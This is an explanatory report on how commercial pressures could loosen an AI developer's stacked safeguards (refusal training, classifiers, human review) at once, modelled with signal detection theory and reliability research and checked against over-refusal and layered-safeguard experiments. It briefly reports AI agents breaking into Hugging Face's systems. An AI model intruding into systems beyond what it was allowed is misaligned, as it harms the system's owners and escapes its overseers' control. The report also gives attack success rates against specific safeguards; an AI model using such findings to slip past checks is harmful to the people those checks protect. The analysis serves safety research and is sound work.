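# How complaints, revenue targets and running costs can loosen all of an AI developer's safeguards together

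## The three pressures and the safeguards they act on

A language model's safeguards are the measures its developer uses to try to stop people from getting harmful help from it, such as instructions for a poison or a working attack on a computer system. Developers usually combine several. They train the model to decline harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, and employ people to examine suspicious accounts and to judge a new model before its release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, describes such combinations as increasingly common, and adds that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

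Safeguards also block some people who meant no harm, use computing power and staff time, and can delay a launch. A developer can reduce these burdens by making a safeguard act on fewer cases, and it can do this to several safeguards within a few months. Whether this happens, and how much protection is lost, matters to anyone who relies on the safeguards to back each other up.

### One request, from the keyboard to the review queue

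Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult. A patient on her ward has swallowed too many tablets, and she wants to know how worried to be. Her request is harmless but looks harmful, because someone planning a poisoning could type the same words.

The developer's handling of her question began months earlier with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Staff write a policy, gather example requests, and reward the model for answering some and declining others. Every safeguard has a threshold, meaning the score or rule above which it acts. In refusal training, the threshold is the boundary between requests to answer and requests to decline, which staff set by writing the policy and choosing the examples. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants factual, historical or preventive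 questions about violence to be answered without operational detail. The boundary can also differ between users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable model, OpenAI trained Astra with an additional, stricter boundary for accounts that it assesses as higher risk. For those accounts, the model refuses most "dual-use" help with computer security, the kind that serves defenders and attackers alike.

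Loosening this layer usually means retraining the model. The developer adds examples in which alarming questions get full answers, or starts to grade refusals to answer them as mistakes, and the next version answers more borderline requests. Outsiders see no setting change, so they can only test the new version against the old one.

When the nurse presses enter, a classifier also checks her question. A classifier is a separate model, or a small add-on to the main one, that scores requests or answers for harm and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models: an input classifier that scores the question and an output classifier that scores the answer. The output classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or a piece of one), and the system cuts the answer off as soon as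 the score passes a threshold. The threshold is a number that engineers can change without retraining anything. The researchers generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. In the sample they print, listing common medications counts as harmless and acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful.

OpenAI describes a two-step filter for biology, chemistry and computer security. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on one of these subjects and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which blocks the answer if it falls into a forbidden category. For some higher-risk uses, the company adds a classifier that monitors the main model's internal signals, and the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a further check runs. Each hand-over from one check to the next has its own threshold. A developer can loosen such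 a system by raising the score at which it blocks, moving a subject from the restricted list to the permitted one, sending fewer conversations to the slower model, or leaving a product out of the checks.

The next layer is review, in which people examine flagged accounts and conversations. If the nurse asks a dozen such questions in one night shift, the automated systems may flag her. OpenAI says trained staff then look at the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the pattern over time, because software can pick up a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. The reviewers can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer examination or close the account. The company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. People appear to do less of the review for biology and computer security, where OpenAI says an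 account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and "in certain cases" to a person.

Policy and investigations staff would normally set the thresholds for this layer: how suspicious an account must look before it enters the queue, what earns a ban, and what justifies calling the police. OpenAI says its enforcement thresholds vary by product and will keep changing. Review loosens when fewer flags reach a person, when reviewers spend less time on each, or when an account gets more chances before a ban. It can also loosen without a rule change. If traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have to dismiss cases faster or leave more unread.

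Another kind of review takes place before the nurse can use the model at all. For Astra, OpenAI compiled an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the report, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Outside testers also contributed, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and four private companies that tried to break the safeguards. The threshold in this review is a standard of evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which leaves a good deal to judgement. Loosening the standard would mean testing for less time, accepting weaker results, or launching with a known gap and a promise to close it later. Senior executives make this decision themselves, whereas an engineering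 team several levels down may choose the score at which a classifier blocks.

### False positives, misses and over-refusal

If a safeguard blocks the nurse's harmless question, it has produced a false positive. If it lets the poisoner's identical question through, it has produced a miss. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, whichever layer causes it, and the nurse may have no way of telling whether the model declined or a filter cut the answer short. A wrongful ban is the same error with worse consequences for the user. One user of OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, complained of losing an account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for security jobs. Nobody has verified the story, but OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool and accepts that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive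 work.

If only a safeguard's threshold changes, reducing false positives increases misses, and vice versa. A better safeguard can reduce both. Published biology figures show both errors changing between models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.917 for not refusing harmless biology prompts and 0.958 for responding safely to the most severe ones. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused fewer harmless prompts (0.989) but was slightly less safe on the severe ones (0.943). Astra then refused slightly more harmless prompts than Sol (0.978) but was safer on the severe ones (0.998).

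Those scores cover the model's own refusals. SecureBio tested a configuration with safeguards on and found a change in the same direction between Sol and Astra. Among requests that SecureBio thought the system should refuse, the share refused rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, so misses roughly halved. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, so false positives rose from 1 in 100 to nearly 5 in 100. The models differ in much besides their thresholds, so these figures do not isolate the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Even so, a product manager who receives the safer model sees several times as many biologists annoyed by the refusal of harmless requests.

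### How each pressure reaches a decision

People whose harmless requests are refused write to support, appeal against bans, post on forums and cancel subscriptions, and support staff and product managers pass the complaints on to whoever runs the safeguards. Someone who wanted a harmful answer and got it has no reason to complain, so complaints record false positives but not misses. Users often cannot tell which safeguard stopped them, so their complaints can reach every team at once as a general demand for fewer refusals. OpenAI anticipated this demand before Astra's launch. It warned that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, said that it expected more friction than it ultimately intended, and promised to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

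The executives who set revenue and growth targets answer to investors for sales and user numbers. They also decide launch dates, staffing and how the product behaves by default, so a target can affect a safeguard without anyone mentioning the safeguard. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, chiefly performance. They argue that the more a developer has to give up, the stronger the incentive to proceed without making the system safe, and they expect private laboratories to resist giving up much for fear of falling behind. They argue from incentives and offer no evidence from inside a company.

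A developer can measure computing cost from its bills and delay from how long users wait. Safeguards add extra computing to each answer, which engineers call inference overhead. From the start, Sharma and colleagues required their classifier design to keep overhead and delay reasonable, to let answers still appear on the screen as the model writes them, and to keep false positives rare enough not to frustrate legitimate users. The classifier's specification therefore addressed two of the three pressures before anyone had deployed it. When OpenAI launched Astra, it added a monitor that checks the model's tool-using work for unauthorised behaviour. The company says it runs this monitor "with significant compute cost".

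Running costs put more pressure on some safeguards than on others. Once training is over, refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, and a refusal is often shorter than the answer it replaces. Classifiers need extra computing for every request they check. Human review requires paying reviewers, and review before release delays revenue from a finished model by weeks. Complaints, by contrast, put pressure on any safeguard that can block a customer's request.

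### Why layers need separate reasons to fail

Developers stack safeguards because they know that each one is flawed. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth. *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents* traces the idea from the moats and double walls of fortresses to the nuclear industry, where engineers first made it a formal principle. It lists as one of the principle's pillars that successive barriers should differ in nature and include organisational as well as technical ones.

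The difference affects how much protection the safeguards give together. Dung and Mai compare ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten almost never fail together if their failures are independent, but they are no better than a single safeguard if they always fail on the same occasions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same condition of independence to layered defences around generative models.

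Safety researchers often picture the principle as slices of Swiss cheese. The image comes from the psychologist James Reason, and Sharma and colleagues also use it for their classifiers. Each slice is a barrier with holes where it is weak, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. In the version that *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* summarises, the holes open and close at random, so they line up through bad luck. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* notes that Reason also allowed for less random causes, counting poor management decisions among the "latent failures" behind the holes. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* recounts that the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen went further, holding that whole systems migrate towards high risk under competitive and economic pressure.

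AI developers already guard against tricks that get past several safeguards because all of them learned from the same examples. OpenAI keeps Astra's training to respond safely on biology separate from its classifiers and later account checks "to decorrelate our safeguards". But a shared budget or a shared instruction to refuse less can still weaken separately trained safeguards together.

### The claim and the replies to it

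The claim to test is that the layers will tend to loosen at the same time and for the same reason, because one organisation is under all three pressures and controls all the layers. This report calls that correlated weakening, and it can happen without recklessness. After a poor quarter, the training team might teach the next model to refuse less, the classifier team might raise the threshold for blocking, and a manager might leave two reviewers' posts unfilled. Each change could be small and easy to defend, partly because the other layers are still there. If the claim is right, an estimate that treats the layers as independent will overstate safety, most of all when business is going badly.

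The claim holds only if the pressures reach the people who set each threshold and move several thresholds in the same direction. Dung and Mai's analysis supports little more than the general form of this worry. They list unwillingness to pay a safety tax as one condition under which several techniques could fail together. But they examine methods of building and training models, not filters or monitoring, and they find that the inexpensive training methods in common use, which also improve the product, do not have this weakness.

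There are three main replies. First, a fall in over-refusal can correct an error. The nurse should have had her answer all along, and a model that has learned to tell her from a poisoner has lost no protection. OpenAI reports such a gain for Astra on its general safety tests, with safer handling of harmful requests and fewer refusals of harmless ones. Second, pressure on costs can produce better safeguards, since a check cheap enough to run on all traffic may catch more than an expensive one that runs on a fraction of it. Third, lawsuits, regulators and business customers who want a product that will not embarrass them push developers the other way, so a common cause can also tighten several layers together. OpenAI describes strengthening refusal training, misuse protections and monitoring for Astra in the weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts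 AI models.

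## A model of how one limit on false positives weakens several layers

Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, provides a way to calculate how much protection a stack of safeguards loses when its developer decides to block fewer harmless requests. It treats each safeguard as a classifier that scores every request and compares the score with a threshold. Refusal training and human review have no numerical threshold, but both separate suspicious cases from innocent ones with some error, so the model fits them approximately.

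### The trade-off in a single layer

Suppose the scores of harmless requests form a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of harmful requests form a bell curve centred on a higher number, d. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the scores in each lie within 1 of its centre. The distance d measures how well the safeguard distinguishes the two kinds of request. At d = 0 it would do no better than chance. The nurse's question falls where the curves overlap, and no threshold can separate it from the identical question asked by the poisoner.

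The false-positive rate is the part of the harmless curve above the threshold, t. The miss rate is the part of the harmful curve below it. If Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − d)

A developer can change t in an afternoon, but raising d takes research. Once the developer fixes a false-positive limit, the first equation determines t and the second determines the miss rate, which nobody has to choose or even know. For a safeguard with d = 2.5, a limit of 1% sets t at 2.33, and the safeguard misses 43% of harmful requests. A limit of 0.1% raises t to 3.09, and the safeguard misses 72%.

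Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used the same procedure in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which tested seven safeguards around two openly available language models. They set four of the seven to block 1% of the same 805 ordinary instructions, then measured how many attacks each one stopped. The 1% rate did not hold for other collections of harmless prompts, so a false-positive limit also depends on whose harmless requests the developer counts.

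### Three layers under one limit

Suppose three such safeguards run in a row, each with d = 2.5, and fail independently, so that one layer missing a harmful request doesn't change the chance that the others miss it. A harmful request succeeds only if all three layers miss it, so the joint miss rate is the product of the three miss rates. If false positives are also independent, the share of harmless requests that at least one layer blocks is one minus the product of the shares that each layer lets through.

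| False-positive limits | Misses in each layer | Harmful requests that pass all three | Harmless requests blocked by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at 1% | 43% | 8% | 3.0% |
| One at 0.1%, two at 1% | 72%, 43%, 43% | 13% | 2.1% |
| All three at 0.1% | 72% | 38% | 0.3% |

Loosening one layer raises the joint miss rate from 8% to 13%, which the developer might well accept. Loosening all three raises it to 38%. Each team sees its own layer's miss rate rise by a factor of about 1.7, but together the three increases multiply the joint miss rate by 4.7.

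Better detectors could offset the whole change. If d rose from 2.5 to 3.26 in every layer, each would miss 43% of harmful requests at the 0.1% limit, the same share as before at the 1% limit, and the joint miss rate would stay at 8%. A tenfold fall in wrongful refusals therefore does not prove that protection has weakened. Layering also keeps some of its value at the looser setting. A single layer that blocked 0.3% of harmless requests, the same share as the three loosened layers together, would miss 60% of harmful ones.

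The proportional loss is larger for strong safeguards. At d = 4, three layers with a 1% limit let through about 1 harmful request in 10,000. With a 0.1% limit, they let through about 6 in 1,000, nearly sixty times as many. These stacks still stop far more than the weaker ones, but a test result from before the limit changed would be much more misleading about them. Attackers also lower the effective d for everything they send by rewording a request until it scores as harmless.

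### Rising misses and correlation

The three layers fail independently in all the joint rates so far. The stack is much weaker at 0.1% only because every layer misses more. The layers' failures become correlated when the limits change over time.

Suppose the developer spends half its time at each limit, perhaps loosening after a weak quarter and tightening after a scandal. The stack lets through 8.0% of harmful requests in strict periods and 37.7% in loose ones, for an average of 22.9%. Someone who knew only each layer's long-run miss rate, 57.7%, would multiply the three rates and get 19.2%. That would be correct if each layer were loose half the time, independently of the others. The average is 3.7 points higher because the layers are all loose at the same time.

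The gap follows from a general fact: the mean of a power exceeds the power of the mean whenever the quantity varies. For two layers the algebra is short. If q is the miss rate that both layers share at a given time, the joint rate at that time is q², and

mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q.

Here q is 14.6 percentage points above its mean in loose periods and 14.6 below it in strict ones, so its variance is 0.146², or 0.021. The joint rate for two layers is 35.4%, whereas multiplying the averages gives 33.3%.

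Eckhardt and Lee derived this result for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They studied a way of making software reliable, for example in flight control, in which several teams write the same program separately and the machine follows the majority. Engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee let some inputs be harder than others, so the share of programmers whose version fails varies from input to input. Two versions can then fail independently on any given input and still fail together more often than chance across all inputs. The excess probability equals the variance of that share. Independence across all inputs holds only if they are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

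They illustrated the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, 0.6. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The two commercial regimes correspond to the two conditions, one with a strict limit and the other with a loose limit.

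A small excess can matter a lot when the target is extreme reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Five versions would bring the system below one failure in a billion if failures were independent, but it would take seventeen with the uneven difficulty they assumed. They had no measurements of how difficulty varies in practice, so the figure of seventeen depends on a distribution they chose because it looked reasonable. They also found cases where adding versions makes a majority vote worse. An extra layer cannot increase misses in a stack where one block is enough to stop a request, because it can only remove some of those that remain.

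Later work is more relevant to changing business conditions. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains joint failures by how components' failure probabilities vary between operating environments. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude from research on redundant software that the assumption of independent failures is untenable, and warn that reliability measured in one environment does not predict reliability in another. By the same logic, a safeguard test run in a strict period may be a poor guide to how the combined safeguards perform six months later.

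### Putting the correlation into one formula

The rise in misses and the correlation both enter the identity that Alotaibi and Ahmed use for two layers. If p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With ρ = 0, the second term vanishes and the joint rate is the product of the two layers' miss rates. With ρ = 1 and equal miss rates, the joint rate equals that of one layer, as in Dung and Mai's case of ten safeguards that always fail together. With a correlation between 0 and 1, a second layer loses some of its value but not all of it. The developer that alternates between limits has a ρ of 0.087, which few safety tests would be large enough to detect.

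If the developer loosens both layers permanently, the correlation between their failures, ρ, returns to zero, but the joint miss rate for two layers rises from 19% to 52%. An auditor who checked only for correlated failures would report that nothing was wrong. Researchers have measured correlations between safeguards in tests at fixed settings, so those results could not reveal such a change either.

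With the three-layer stack, a developer that always kept the strict limit would let through 8.0% of attacks. Loosening each layer half the time, at unrelated times, raises the figure to 19.2%, and loosening them all at the same times raises it to 22.9%. The layers' higher average miss rates therefore account for about three-quarters of the increase, and the correlation between layers accounts for the rest. An attacker who can wait for a loose period gets through 38% of the time, whatever the average.

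The proportions depend on how good the detectors are. At d = 4, the same alternation gives a joint miss rate of 0.30%, while multiplying the averages gives 0.15%, so the correlation accounts for slightly more than half of the increase over a permanently strict stack. A developer with excellent safeguards therefore has to check whether they are loose at the same time, in addition to how loose they are, which should be the main concern for a developer with mediocre safeguards.

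The identity describes two safeguards that examine the same input side by side. But Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that deployed safeguards usually run in sequence, and that one that rewrites a prompt changes what the next one examines. They also note that ρ cannot reach 1 unless the two layers have equal miss rates, which makes raw correlations hard to compare between pairs of layers.

### How one pressure reaches several layers

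The calculation assumes that the limits change together, which could happen in several ways. One is that users see only the total refusal rate. Suppose that complaints lead a manager to demand that wrongful refusals fall from 3% to 0.3%. In the worked example, loosening one layer lowers the rate only to 2.1%. Even switching that layer off would leave the other two blocking 2% of harmless requests, so the manager can reach the target only by changing all three. This depends on the layers causing roughly equal shares of the wrongful refusals. If one badly tuned filter causes most of the complaints, the developer can fix that filter and leave the rest alone.

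Sharing test sets can also make programs more likely to fail together. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended the NASA model to programs that their developers test and repair. Two programs that failed independently on a given input before testing still do so afterwards if each gets its own randomly chosen tests, but generally not if both get the same tests. A fault that the shared tests miss can survive in both programs, and the chance of a joint failure rises by a variance term like the one above.

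An AI developer's equivalent is a set of alarming but harmless prompts that both the refusal-training team and the classifier team use to reduce over-refusal. Both layers may learn to allow the same kinds of request, along with harmful requests that resemble them. Separate test sets would avoid this, but they cost money to build. Popov and Littlewood show that when tests are expensive to write and cheap to run, it may be better to run both sets on both programs, because this removes more faults from each. A shared test set can make the layers more alike and still leave the stack safer than it was before.

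Management connects the layers more directly, since one instruction to refuse less often can reach every team in the same week. Popov and Littlewood suggest that their mathematics could also describe a mistaken instruction that goes to every programming team and makes all the programs fail on the same inputs, but they left the detailed modelling for later.

Running costs can also weaken the layers, because a developer can save computing by checking fewer requests. A classifier that misses 43% of the harmful requests it examines, but examines only a random half of the traffic, misses 72% overall, which happens to be the same miss rate as when its false-positive limit is cut tenfold. If two of the three layers are classifiers that each skip half the traffic independently, the joint miss rate is 22%. If both skip the same half, perhaps because the developer has exempted one product from both,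 it is 26%.

### Drift towards the safety boundary

Signal detection theory describes what happens when a limit loosens, but not why limits loosen. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offers one explanation. He pictured an organisation moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond one it goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third its operations are no longer safe. Management pushes work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and employees push it away from overload by looking for easier ways to do their jobs. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Because the two pressures push these variations away from bankruptcy and overload, work drifts towards the boundary of safe operation.

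Rasmussen thought safety campaigns work, but only as long as someone keeps them up. He considered it more promising to make the boundary visible, so that people know how close they are to it.

Rasmussen expected defence in depth to make the drift harder to notice. When several defences protect against the same accident, weakening one has no immediate visible effect. Whether that is safe depends on the condition of the others, which people in other departments control. He concluded that such defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time" when cost pressure dominates. His example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. In his diagram of the causes, different people at different times made decisions about the ship's stability, passenger numbers, truck loads, berths and timetables, each trying to run one part of the business efficiently. None of them could easily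 see how these decisions combined.

The classifier team that moves its threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 is in a similar position. The change raises joint misses from 8% to 13% if the other layers are still strict, and from 22% to 38% if they have already been loosened. The team cannot tell which increase it is causing unless it knows the state of the other layers.

Rasmussen's evidence is limited because he drew it largely from investigations of disasters, which provide little information about organisations that came under the same pressures and corrected themselves in time. Researchers have since turned his account into a computer simulation, which reproduces the drift in a variety of scenarios, according to the abstract of *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*. This supports the logic of his account, since the assumed pressures produce the behaviour he described. It does not show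 whether real companies face pressures of that strength.

### Loosening one layer because another has improved

A competent developer might instead strengthen one layer and loosen another. For example, if its researchers build a better classifier, it might use the gain to relax refusal training, which users find more irritating. In the three-layer example with 1% limits, raising d from 2.5 to about 2.98 in one layer allows another layer's false positive limit to fall to 0.1% while the joint miss rate stays at 8%. Harmless users then encounter fewer refusals, with no loss of overall protection.

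The mathematics of redundant software allows for this. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the NASA result to programs written by different methods, where inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. The variance in the earlier formula then becomes a covariance:

joint failure rate = (mean rate of A × mean rate of B) + covariance of the two rates.

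A covariance can be negative, and the pair then misses less than independence would predict. If two layers with d = 2.5 keep swapping limits, so that at any time one is at 1% and the other at 0.1%, their joint miss rate is 31.1%. It would be 33.3% if they changed at unrelated times, and 35.4% if they loosened and tightened together.

Rasmussen's work also gives some support to this prediction. He observed that people often respond to an added safety margin by using it up, and cited radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. A team that hears of a better classifier might relax its own layer in response, and a second team could do the same without either telling the other. If one layer's d rises to 2.98 and both of the others move to 0.1%, the joint miss rate is 13%, even though each team could truthfully say that the new classifier makes up for that team's change.

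If safeguards are weakening together, several layers should loosen soon after a surge in complaints, a missed revenue target or a shortage of computing power, with no improvement elsewhere to justify it. If the developer is compensating, a layer should loosen only after tests have shown that another has improved. Dated records of each layer's settings would show the order of events, and internal documents would show whether anyone calculated the joint miss rate before approving the change. Repeated tests of the whole stack with comparable attacks would also help, because the joint miss rate should rise under correlated weakening and stay roughly steady under compensation.

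A fall in the total refusal rate fits both accounts and cannot decide between them. To learn whether a developer improved a detector or merely moved its threshold, an outsider needs both error rates from before and after. Rearranging the two equations for a single layer gives

d = Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) + Φ⁻¹(1 − miss rate),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position on the bell curve. A better detector raises d, and a moved threshold leaves it unchanged.

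In SecureBio's biology tests, Astra blocked more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and missed fewer harmful ones. The formula gives a d of 2.74 for Sol and 2.62 for Astra. Because these values are close, the change looks more like a stricter threshold than a better detector, if bell curves are a fair approximation. But the calculation treats each configuration as a single layer, so it could hide opposite changes in the layers within it. Detecting those would require separate error rates for the model's own refusals, the classifiers and the account checks.

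## Experiments on over-refusal and on stacked safeguards

Researchers have tested parts of the bell-curve model, in which fewer refusals mean more misses. They have compared how often models refuse, attacked stacks of safeguards, and changed how a model learns to refuse. They compared finished models, or safeguards with fixed settings, and did not vary commercial pressure. Their results can therefore indicate how much protection a loosened safeguard loses, but not whether complaints or a tight budget would make a developer loosen it.

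### Models that refuse less

XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure over-refusal. It contains 250 handwritten prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reported that newer models such as Llama-3-70b could answer nearly all of them properly, and introduced a larger, harder test.

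The researchers used an openly available model with few safety restrictions to write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, including violence, privacy and self-harm. The same model rewrote each request into five harmless ones that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was really harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts. The researchers selected about 1,000 of them for a harder set because at least three leading models had refused each one. They also included 600 harmful prompts so that a model cannot score well by answering everything.

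Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both sets of prompts. This is roughly what we would expect if the models differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing and only slightly in how well they told the two kinds of prompt apart.

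Successive releases of one product come closer to showing what a developer does over time. The earliest version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo that the researchers tested refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts, a later 2023 version refused 38%, and the 2024 version refused 13%. The 2024 version also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts, and the researchers concluded that OpenAI seemed to have reduced over-refusal at the expense of safety. They saw the same trade-off in Meta's Llama models, where the 70-billion-parameter version refused 96% of the hard harmless prompts, then 38%, then 3% over three generations. Google moved the other way, with Gemini 1.0 Pro refusing 10% and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, refusing 88%. The newer model was also significantly safer.

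The GPT-4 models were an exception to this pattern. They refused about as few harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5-turbo but were much safer, so OpenAI had done more than change the threshold. But SecureBio still found the trade-off in 2026 when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The percentages for the hard set exaggerate how often people encounter over-refusal, because the researchers chose prompts that models had already refused. Some of these prompts may also be harmful. When Cui and colleagues checked their three voting models against expert labels, the vote had wrongly judged 16% of the harmful prompts to be harmless. They estimated that just under 2% of the prompts in a finished collection would be harmful. The share could be higher in the hard set, since a prompt that several models refuse is more likely to be harmful, and a cautious model would then be right to refuse some of them.

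They also showed that a developer can easily change a model's refusal threshold without retraining it. They added a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's message, telling it to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5-turbo then refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused around 20% more of the harmful prompts but only about 10% more of the harmless ones. If a developer deleted such an instruction after complaints, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts would therefore fall by different amounts depending on the model. Most of the extra defences they tried against adversarial prompts also increased both kinds of refusal. Studies of such defences often report only the share of attacks stopped, which leaves out the added refusals of harmless prompts.

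### Seven safeguards around two open models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested what happens when a developer stacks safeguards. Their seven were:

- a filter for text that the main model finds improbable
- a statistical check for odd-looking text
- two activation probes, which are very cheap classifiers that read the main model's internal signals
- a separate classifier that examines prompts and answers
- a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse
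- a procedure that gives the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of its responses

The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The researchers chose it because it refuses relatively little, and they could measure whether safeguards fail together only if the safeguards sometimes failed. An automated search looked for adversarial prompts that would get the model to carry out 100 harmful tasks. The search adapted to each safeguard in turn and ran three times against each, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard.

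With no safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded. The separate classifier reduced this to 3%, and the majority procedure to 65%. The other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%, which is within the margin of error of the result with no safeguard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all the safeguards on the same 800 adversarial prompts. The two text filters and the two probes were the four layers limited to blocking 1% of an outside set of harmless instructions. They barely changed the outcome, blocking 0, 7, 0 and 30 of the adversarial prompts, and the model answered the rest as it would have without the layer.

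In the bell-curve model, the adversarial prompts had pushed d close to zero for these layers. At d = 0, cutting the false-positive limit from 1% to 0.1% raises misses only from 99% to 99.9%, so loosening the four layers would have let through very few additional prompts from this adversary. It could have let through many more harmful requests from people who type them plainly. One of the probes blocked 89% of the harmful tasks in their original wording. A slightly stricter threshold would not have helped that probe block the adapted prompts, because even the highest-scoring of them fell well short of the existing threshold. At the existing threshold, the probe already blocked 26% of the harmless prompts that the benchmark pairs with its harmful ones.

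#### Why a null result on correlation does not mean independence

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 tasks got past each safeguard and correlated the records. The correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the separate classifier, which let almost nothing through. On their own, these figures would suggest that the safeguards share blind spots.

But the researchers also ran the search three times against the model with no safeguard, and the results of those runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.620. The correlation for any pair of safeguards was at most 0.026 higher than this, while the three correlations behind the average differed from each other by as much as 0.094. The experiment therefore found no evidence that any two safeguards fail together more often than two attacks on the unprotected model succeed together.

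The correlation of 0.6 is far above the near-zero value that independence would require. The search beat one probe in 75% of attempts and the other in 73%. If these outcomes were independent, it would have beaten both on about 55% of the tasks, but it did so on 67%.

Much of the excess arises because some tasks are easy to get out of the model and others are hard, whichever safeguard is in place. Controlling for this removed 71% of the average correlation. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for inputs of uneven difficulty. The cause does not change how many harmful requests get through both layers, but it does affect the remedy. Replacing one safeguard with another of a different design may achieve little if both fail on the tasks that the main model carries out most readily. Training the model to refuse those tasks might achieve more.

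#### Attacks on the assembled stack

A developer who tests each safeguard separately might assume that the full stack fails only on tasks where every layer failed on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of attacks on the combined safeguards.

| Safeguards | Best one alone | Predicted from separate tests | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
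| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| One probe and the instruction to refuse | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| One text filter and the majority procedure | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All except the separate classifier | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The percentages are the shares of attacks that succeeded. None of the four pairs stopped more attacks than its stronger member alone, so a developer who added the second layer would have used more computing and refused more requests without gaining measurable protection. The stack of six improved on its best member, but by less than half as much as predicted from the separate tests. This shortfall appeared even though nobody had loosened any safeguard, so an overestimate of a stack's strength is not in itself a sign of commercial pressure.

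The predictions also failed for harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60% of the matched harmless prompts, which gives a predicted over-refusal rate of 60%. The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts out of 100 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to two safeguards that alter what the model receives and together produce refusals that neither causes alone. If a user complains about one of those 23 prompts, each team could test its own safeguard, find that it allows the prompt, and reasonably conclude that another team is at fault.

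These results also give reason to doubt that loosening or removing a layer always reduces safety. The separate classifier alone refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts and let through 3% of attacks. Adding the other six layers raised over-refusal to 83% and reduced successful attacks to 2%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. On this evidence, a developer could respond to complaints by removing those six layers and lose almost no protection against attacks.

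A second type of search suggests that removing them would be a mistake. It tried about one-thirtieth as many candidate prompts, yet it got past the separate classifier in 19% of attempts, compared with 22% against the model with no safeguard. The instruction to refuse, which had been useless against the first search, reduced the success rate to 7%. A developer who had removed that instruction after the first test would have discarded the safeguard that did best in the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's measured strength is specific to a particular combination of stack, adversary and target model.

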